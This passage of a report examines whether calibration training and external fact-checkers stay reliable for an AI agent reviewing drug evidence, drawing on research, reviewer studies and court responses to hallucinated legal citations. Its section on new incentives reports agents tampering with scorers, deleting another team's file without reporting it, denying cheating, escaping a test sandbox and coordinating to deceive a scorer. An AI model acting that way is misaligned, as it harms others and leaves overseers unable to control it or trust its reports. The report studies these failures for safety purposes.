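The LLMs' results are encouraging for building a check that works across subjects, but the test was easier than a real review. Every claim came with its source document, so nobody had to build or search a new collection of documents. The researchers also removed 383 CliniFact claims with inconclusive evidence, though a drug review would contain many such claims.

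### Trained confidence on a new subject

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence, roughly halved the calibration error of ordinary RLVR on unseen datasets, although results varied widely between datasets. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) examined a larger change of setting in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state its uncertainty on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

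Their method gives the model a target for each question instead of only telling it whether the answer was right. The model first answers the question several times, and a program measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The measure is an entropy,

H = −Σ λ log λ

where the λ values describe how the answers group together and add up to 1. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If all ten are unrelated, it is log 10, or about 2.3. A standard statistical method called Platt scaling then uses questions with known answers to convert H into a probability of error. That probability, t, is the target. During reinforcement learning, a model that states an uncertainty of u receives

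R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

With a target of 30%, stating 50% earns 0.80, and anything from 25% to 35% earns the maximum of 0.95. The answers stay fixed during this training, so it can't make them worse.

The researchers compared this with a reward based on the Brier score. The ranking score in the table is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher confidence. Assigning confidence at random would score about 50%.

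| Training | ECE, factual questions | ECE, mathematics | Ranking score, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.32 | 54% |
| None, but with written reasoning about uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.22 | 62% |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Entropy-based target | 0.07 | 0.03 | 67% |

Both kinds of training improved calibration on factual questions, but only one improved it on mathematics. A developer who tested the Brier version only on factual questions would have had no reason to expect an error of 0.33 on mathematics. The result doesn't refute RLCR, which also trains the model to produce correct answers by rewarding them, and it comes from one small model and one new subject.

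The two trained versions ranked mathematics answers equally well, but neither ranked them very well. An ECE of 0.03 with a ranking score of 67% means the model's confidence was about right on average, but the model often gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one.

### From single answers to long tasks

An agent that works for hours can state its confidence before it has an answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to state their confidence as a number at every step of difficult research tasks. The models had between 27 billion and a trillion parameters and could search the web and open pages up to 80 times per task.

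Halfway through their runs, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. The final ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so confidence matched or exceeded the success rate in every confidence band.

The final confidence was still useful for ranking runs. Given one successful run and one failed run, the successful one had the higher final confidence 85% of the time. When confidence was measured halfway through the runs, that rate was at most 60%, and at 90% of the way through it was still below 70%.

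Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a school headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, stating 70% confidence and then 65%. Its confidence was 60% when it switched to searching for Nobel laureates, and 55% when it combined the two clues. The combined search led to Francis L. Bartels, and the agent's confidence rose to 95% as it confirmed the answer. The early numbers applied to searches it later abandoned. On the benchmark this example comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch.

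On programming tasks, confidence halfway through was more informative, with ranking scores between 66% and 78% for the three models tested. A command that changes files limits what the agent can do next, unlike a web search, which the agent can drop without consequence. So results from coding agents may not hold for an agent that reviews trials.

Li and colleagues asked the models for their confidence without training them to state it accurately. Their results therefore show how far ordinary training falls short on long tasks, but not how well calibration training carries over to those tasks.

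#### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to estimate their own chance of success. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In each round of training, the agent tried the same task six times and stated at every step how likely it was to succeed in the end. The main part of the reward for each step was based on the Brier score and compared the stated confidence with the outcome of the whole attempt, rather than the correctness of one answer.

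Across four versions of the reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Answering "5.7%" at every step would have given an ECE of almost zero.

The agent did learn more than that. The ranking score over the first three steps rose from 69% to between 74% and 79%. The most confident tenth of those early steps led to success 49% of the time before training and between 56% and 66% of the time afterwards.

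Hathidara then separated two abilities that this score combines: recognising which tasks are hard, and recognising which of several attempts at the same task is going badly. Training improved the first but had no clear effect on the second, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the measure of success. At the hospital, such an agent might warn that a drug is difficult to review but fail to warn that today's review of it has gone wrong.

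The agent also improved at judging attempts early on in a second environment, a set of text games called TextWorld. This shows that the method works in both environments, but because Hathidara trained the agent again in TextWorld, the experiment doesn't test whether confidence learned in one carries over to the other. An agent that has learned to expect failure could be far too pessimistic in an environment where most attempts succeed.

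#### Calibrating an agent from outside

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a separate program to predict whether an agent's run had succeeded, without changing the agent. This makes their method an external check, whereas Hathidara's is training. The program uses the probabilities the model gave to each fragment of text it wrote, so it can't work with a commercial model that doesn't provide them.

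The program uses these probabilities to calculate 48 features of the run, such as how the agent's certainty changed between steps and how steady it was at the end. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight and turns the total into a probability of success. Because it has so few parameters, the researchers could fit it on 100 to 400 runs with known outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the fitted program to other tasks without adjusting it. The table compares these results with those of a program fitted on the new tasks.

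| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE: carried over | ECE: fitted there | Ranking score: carried over | Ranking score: fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 73% | 73% |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 63% | 71% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (MATH500) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 79% | 82% |
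| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro) | Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 65% | 64% |
| All seven question sets | Assistant tasks with tools (GAIA) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 65% | 69% |

The program carried over well between similar tasks. Fitting it on a wide mixture of tasks also helped with GAIA, which was a new kind of work for it. But on Humanity's Last Exam its probabilities were wrong by 50 percentage points on average, and nothing in its output revealed this. The program had the same problem as trained confidence, even though it is outside the model.

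Its ranking on that exam was as good as that of the program fitted there. Jenane and colleagues' Brier version also ranked mathematics answers as well as its rival did, despite a much larger calibration error. The overconfident agents that Li and colleagues studied still ranked finished runs well. The order of confidence scores seems to carry over to new settings better than their values do.

The hospital can therefore correct the numbers from either approach inexpensively. It can check a sample of the agent's work in the new setting and rescale the numbers to match how often the results were right. If only half of the claims stated at 90% turn out to be right, it should treat 90% as 50%. Rescaling can't improve the ranking, though, so with a score of 65% the hospital would still often doubt the wrong claim.

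### New incentives to mislead

A new subject or a longer task doesn't give the agent a reason to mislead anyone. Researchers study incentives by building tasks in which cheating is easier than doing the work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of this kind, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

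*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

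| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences at the extremes are too large to be chance, but many of those in between could be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

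The figures show that some current models rarely cheat on tasks where others cheat most of the time. A hospital can't assume that one model's result holds for its whole family, since cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The figures are much weaker evidence that training has made a model honest, because the models also differ in size, data and ability. A more capable agent may cheat less because it can do the task properly. To test honesty training, an experiment would have to compare versions of the same model with and without it.

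Cheating is also different from dishonesty, since an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and report it truthfully, or follow every rule and still overstate its evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. All five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These denials are more direct evidence about the models' honesty than the cheating is.

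All such rates depend on what the testers can detect. The AI Security Institute treats its own as lower bounds because the LLM that reviews the runs may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its cheating figures show what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. The rates also depend on the instructions models receive, so a low rate under one set of instructions may not hold under another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that telling models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks reduced cheating considerably but did not end it.

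Bad habits learned in training can also carry over to new settings. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. If a developer trains a model on a checker's verdicts, a loophole in the checker could therefore do harm well beyond the claims it grades.

An external check that compares a number with an official record gives the same result under a new incentive, whatever the agent stands to gain. But this holds only for what the check covers. A program that measured free space would have passed the agent that deleted another team's file, because nobody had programmed it to test for that.

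The check must also be out of the agent's reach. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Whether anyone notices the failure

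Supporters of external checks can argue that a check fails more safely than a trained model in a new setting. If a claim is outside the check's subject, the check finds no matching record and either rejects the claim or gives no verdict, so the hospital can see that something is wrong, whereas a badly calibrated model keeps stating 90% confidence.

Checks that treat missing evidence as a failure withhold approval in a new setting until they have evidence to check against. For example, Solatorio's display software would leave every figure in a supplier's accounts unmarked until someone connected it to a database of accounts. Checks that judge meaning do not work this way. The table shows how the checkers in Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' study treated claims that deserved support and claims that the source did not settle.

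| Checker | Supported claims that it confirmed | Unsettled claims that it wrongly called supported |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 68% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 3% |

Qwen3 mostly failed as supporters of checks expect, by withholding support from claims that deserved it. An evidence gate using the entailment model would have let through 447 clinical claims that their sources did not settle and shown them to the reader as supported. Zhang and colleagues' program also failed on Humanity's Last Exam without any visible sign of error.

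Models sometimes show signs of failure. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, final confidence was on average 15 points higher than earlier confidence in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones. Treating final confidence below 90% as a warning would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the warnings would have been right. But the hospital could learn this only from runs with known outcomes. Someone who took the mean confidence of 65% at face value would have expected twice as many successes as there were.

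The difference in how the approaches carry over depends less on whether the safeguard is inside or outside the model than on whether it can decline to give a verdict. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can abstain, unlike a checker that must turn every score into a verdict. Designers can guarantee abstention in strict checks, whereas a model may stop abstaining when the subject changes.

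If a gate rejects most claims about a supplier's accounts, the agent may have invented them or the gate may lack the right records. To find out which, or to detect a failure that gives no visible sign, someone has to label claims from the new setting. A random sample of 100 gives a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points for a checker's accuracy, which is small enough to detect a drop from 74% to 27%. The sample must include claims that the evidence doesn't settle, because the entailment model's rule looked sound when such claims were missing.

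A sample of ordinary work won't show how an agent behaves under a new incentive. If the hospital plans to judge the agent by how many reviews it finishes, the hospital has to test the agent under that rule, include some reviews that can't be finished, and see whether the agent admits that it couldn't finish them.

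## How much checking is left to people

Whichever safeguard the hospital uses, someone there still has to choose which claims to check, read the evidence and judge whether it supports them. The amount of work depends on how many claims need checking, and the number of errors that get through also depends on how well people judge the claims they review.

### Whether readers look at citations

Citations are meant to let readers check a claim, but they can also reassure readers who check nothing. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations from a web search on the finished answer, while others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

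Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the gain was 0.39 points for relevant citations and about 0.13 for random ones. But readers had to hover over a citation's number to see where it led, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Relevant and random citations looked identical in the other 90%, so trust rose mainly because readers saw a number in brackets, and the difference between the two gains is probably mostly chance.

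Readers who looked at a citation rated the answer lower. This doesn't show that looking reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 among readers who had looked at the citations, about the same as answers with no citation.

Readers seem to check little even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to assess answers from nine AI systems without mentioning the references. Hover and click rates for references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems, but the low rates match what Ding and colleagues found.

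People's own accounts suggest more checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will open source 3 just because the link is there. If it wants the drug review checked, it will have to assign someone to do it.

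### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer checking claims can work from the full source, extracts or another AI's opinion. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared these three options in a study of 162 people in the United States, with 54 in each group.

The participants read AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened species and marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Each article had five answers, covering details such as the study's location and main finding, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the whole article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last read a short explanation by an LLM.

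| Evidence available | Time per answer | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is estimated from the two before it. In the explanation group, people judged 80.8 of every 100 answers correctly and accepted 86.5. The difference, −5.7, equals the wrong answers they rejected minus the wrong answers they accepted. About 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, so people must have rejected about 12 of those, or 40%.

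The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanation group was clearly worse at catching wrong answers. Its overall accuracy fell little because it accepted nearly all the right ones. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that explanations save almost half the time with little loss of accuracy. It would miss that reviewers now let through most of the errors they were supposed to catch.

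The paragraphs cut checking time by more than a quarter with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, they made people somewhat too suspicious, so people accepted fewer than the roughly 70% of answers they should have accepted. The paragraphs may also work less well for answers that summarise several parts of a text. People with the whole article judged those answers most accurately, though their lead over the paragraph group could be due to chance.

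Irons and colleagues made the explanations unusually one-sided by instructing the LLM to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a supposed checker that was told to defend every answer, and a checker that looked for faults might mislead them less. The participants were also members of the public, with less at stake than a hospital pharmacist.

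Even so, the result supports using checkers that show reviewers where to look. Sauron's receipts, which give the exact location of each piece of evidence, resemble the paragraphs in this study. A checker that returns only a confident verdict and a few sentences of reasoning is closer to the explanations.

Confidence scores from a well-trained model raise a similar problem, because readers have to know what the scores mean. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. Several people switched between meanings within one interview.

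Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had source icons, a confidence label or a percentage.

Among people who saw an indication of confidence, those told it was high rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those told it was low. People also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Once Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust.

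Participants couldn't open the sources or search for themselves, so the study doesn't measure whether a low score would have sent them to check. But it suggests that printing "60%" beside a claim will achieve little by itself. A hospital would do better to tie the score to a rule, such as requiring a pharmacist to look up every claim scored below 90%.

### How many claims need review

Suppose the agent's drug reviews contain 1,000 claims, and the evidence doesn't support 40 of them. Assume for now that a person who checks a claim always judges it correctly.

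A checker that detects 97% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 2% of supported ones, as Sauron did on planted faults, would flag

0.97 × 40 + 0.02 × 960 = 38.8 + 19.2 = 58

claims. People review those 58, and about 1 unsupported claim gets through.

Now suppose there is no checker, but the developer has trained the model to state calibrated confidence that the evidence supports each claim. The model states 99% confidence in 800 claims and 84% in the other 200. The first group contains 0.01 × 800 = 8 errors and the second 0.16 × 200 = 32. If people review only the 200 less certain claims, they find 32 errors and miss the other 8.

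These figures favor the checker on both counts, but they assume that it can check every claim. In the reports that *DEER* examined, only 62.5% of verifiable claims had an explicit citation. At that rate, a verifier that covered only cited claims would check 625 of the 1,000. If errors are equally common in cited and uncited claims, 25 of the 40 errors are in cited ones. The verifier flags 0.97 × 25 + 0.02 × 600, or about 36 claims, and misses 0.75 of an error. The 15 errors in uncited claims also get through, so about 16 errors remain.

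The model's confidence can help with the claims that the verifier doesn't cover. If the doubtful claims are spread evenly too, 75 of the 375 uncited claims have 84% confidence and contain 12 errors. Reviewing them as well brings the total to about 111 reviews and leaves 0.75 + 3, or about 4 errors.

Overconfidence undermines both methods that use the model's scores. Suppose the same model, with the same 40 errors, gives 99% to 150 of the 200 claims that should get 84%. Only 50 claims now look doubtful. The 950 claims at 99% contain 32 errors (8 + 24), where the hospital would expect about 10.

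| What people review | Reviews, calibrated model | Errors left | Reviews, overconfident model | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged by a checker that covers everything | 58 | 1 | 58 | 1 |
| Claims that the model doubts | 200 | 8 | 50 | 32 |
| Flagged claims, when the checker covers only cited ones | 36 | 16 | 36 | 16 |
| The same, plus uncited claims that the model doubts | 111 | 4 | 55 | 13 |

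The hospital would see the overconfident model as an improvement. In the last row, the number of reviews falls by half, and the model's stated confidence still implies that only about 4 errors remain.

The checker's figures are just as uncertain. Sauron detected 73% of real errors from another benchmark, and at that rate the first method would leave 11 errors instead of 1. Errors may also be unevenly spread. If the agent tends to omit a citation when it has no evidence, the uncited claims will contain more than 15 errors. None of these methods counts omissions, so the missing 600-patient trial would not appear in the table.

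Reviewers also make mistakes, and their mistakes can matter more than the checker's. In the combined method with a calibrated model, 36 of the 111 claims that people review (32%) are wrong, close to the 30% in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. If the hospital's reviewers performed like the group that saw paragraphs, they would miss 7 of the 36, leaving 11 errors in total. If they performed like the group that read AI explanations, they would miss about 22, leaving 25 in total.

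The 111 reviews would take about an hour at 33 seconds each. Checking all 1,000 claims against whole documents would take nearly 13 hours at 46 seconds each. Clinical trials are harder to read than news articles, so the real times would be longer, but the ratio is why hospitals would want a safeguard that narrows what people have to check.

### Citation checking in the courts

Lawyers have faced this problem publicly because their opponents and judges read their citations. In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that existing rules gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring their filings were accurate. According to LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023), he ordered the lawyers and their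 firm to pay $5,000 and to notify each judge to whom the brief had falsely attributed an opinion.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained about 712 decisions by late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

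The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, which still had more than five weeks to run. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that he also credits greater awareness of the problem. The figures don't show how much of the fall is due to better training and how much to search tools, citation checkers or more careful lawyers.

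These figures also cover only errors that somebody noticed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. If AI systems now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count could fall faster than the actual number of errors.

#### The duty to verify

Courts have responded mainly by holding people responsible for the documents they file. Some also ask about AI use. *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. If so, those who drafted the filing must certify that a person reviewed the AI's text for accuracy.

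Florida has moved away from such disclosures. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) barred lower courts in the state from imposing their own AI certificates, which had come to vary from court to court. Instead, everyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule doesn't prescribe how to check, so a lawyer may rely on software but bears the risk if it fails.

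The federal appeals court in Denver is stricter about how citations are checked. Henderson reports that its November 2026 rule requires parties to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can strike a document, dismiss an appeal or impose financial penalties for violations. Under this rule, a lawyer can use a checker to decide which citations to look at first, but still has to look at all of them.

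#### What the checking tools catch

Writing for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that builds legal research tools, Hicks lists common AI mistakes and how to catch each one. The table adapts that list and includes a newer kind of tool that also checks whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

| Layer | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the citation | A case that does not exist | A real case that doesn't support the point |
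| Automated support check | A real case cited for the wrong point | A case that a later court has overturned |
| Citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case | A case that is no longer good law | A sound case that the brief misdescribes |
| A careful reading of the case | Misquotations and misstated rulings | A stronger argument that the brief leaves out |
| A lawyer who knows the client's case | Needless concessions and dropped arguments | Whatever that lawyer overlooks |

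Checking whether a cited case exists takes little effort. The Free Law Project's lookup service for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a free tool that uses LLMs to test whether each case exists and supports the text. It takes about eight minutes per document. The developers tried it on 26 court filings with false citations, but the announcement gives no error rates, so a lawyer can't yet use the tool to decide how much to read.

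Many errors would pass the first layer of checking. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado listed errors such as misquotations of real cases, legal principles that did not appear in the decisions cited for them, and cases attributed to the wrong court.

Repairing an error can make it harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd, in which the defendants complained of invented quotations in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations. The next day he or she filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A program that compared quotations with the original decisions would have flagged the first version and passed the second. An AI agent that gets one chance to repair a rejected claim could likewise turn a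 false quotation into a false paraphrase.

When lawyers don't check their own briefs, the work passes to others. In October 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma wrote in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* that a series of filings "were trusted, but never verified". A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. They had first tried to collect the money from him directly and got what the judge called the "runaround". Patients and prescribing doctors have no opposing lawyer with a reason to look up the hospital's sources, so an unchecked error in a drug review is more likely to go uncorrected.

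### Who maintains the checker

A lookup is reliable only if someone keeps invented material out of the collection it searches. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his decision in *Mata*. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main commercial research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded its full text and added links from its citations, some of which led to other invented cases. Within a few days they had removed the searchable text, replaced it with an image and added a warning. Until then, a program that searched either service for the opinion's text could have found it.

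Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations and try to disable the links, though they have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same reference number. On June 5, 2026, Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, so at least 92 decisions had a warning on Lexis but none on Westlaw. When Westlaw reworded its warning, an alert that the library's author had set up to find such cases stopped working.

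Buying another AI tool doesn't remove the need for upkeep. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Judging whether a case is still good law also takes specialists. The Free Law Project is building a free citator, and more than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped create the set of labelled cases for testing it. Commercial citators do this work, but many people who represent themselves can't afford the subscriptions.

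A hospital's checker would need similar care. Somebody has to add corrections and retractions to its collection of trials, update the matching rules and retest the checker when the LLM inside it changes. If the supplier does this, the hospital needs to know when each change happens.

Someone other than the maintainer should also check a sample of the claims the checker passes. People see the claims it flags, so they soon notice false alarms but not the errors it misses. In the example with 1,000 claims, a checker that detects 97% of unsupported claims passes 942 claims, of which about 1 is unsupported. If its detection rate fell to 50%, it would pass 961, including 20 unsupported ones, and reviewers would have fewer flagged claims to check. A random sample of 300 passed claims would then contain about 6 unsupported ones, compared with fewer than 1 before. Checking that sample takes almost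 three hours at 33 seconds per claim.

An auditor can save time by planting claims known to be false and counting how many the checker flags. A hundred planted claims would be enough to reveal a detection rate of 50%. But planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones, so this can't fully replace checking a random sample.

### Who audits a claim of honesty

If a developer advertises a model as honest or well calibrated, a hospital can't confirm this from a single answer. Testing calibration takes a large sample of answers, particularly at the high confidence levels where the hospital would like to stop checking.

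In the example, 1% of the claims the calibrated model makes with 99% confidence are wrong, compared with 3.4% for the overconfident version. A sample of 100 such claims would contain about 1 error from the calibrated model and 3 from the overconfident one, too close to tell them apart reliably. A sample of 400 would contain about 4 and 13, but checking it takes more than three times the work of the 111 reviews in the combined method, so it makes sense only if the hospital can spread that work over many reports.

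The developer can run such tests more cheaply, but it has an interest in the result and may not use questions like the hospital's. Outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can compare models and look for cheating, but their average results don't show how often a 99% claim about a drug trial is wrong. A sensible division of the work would have the developer disclose how it trained and tested the model, an independent tester use tasks the developer hasn't seen, and the hospital sample its own reports. A commercial developer can change the model at any time, so the contract should fix the version or require notice of a new one. Otherwise the hospital may rely on an audit of a model it no longer uses.

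The court rules give the buyer a reason to insist on this. Florida's rule applies to whoever signs the filing, with no exception for a lawyer whose supplier promised an honest model.
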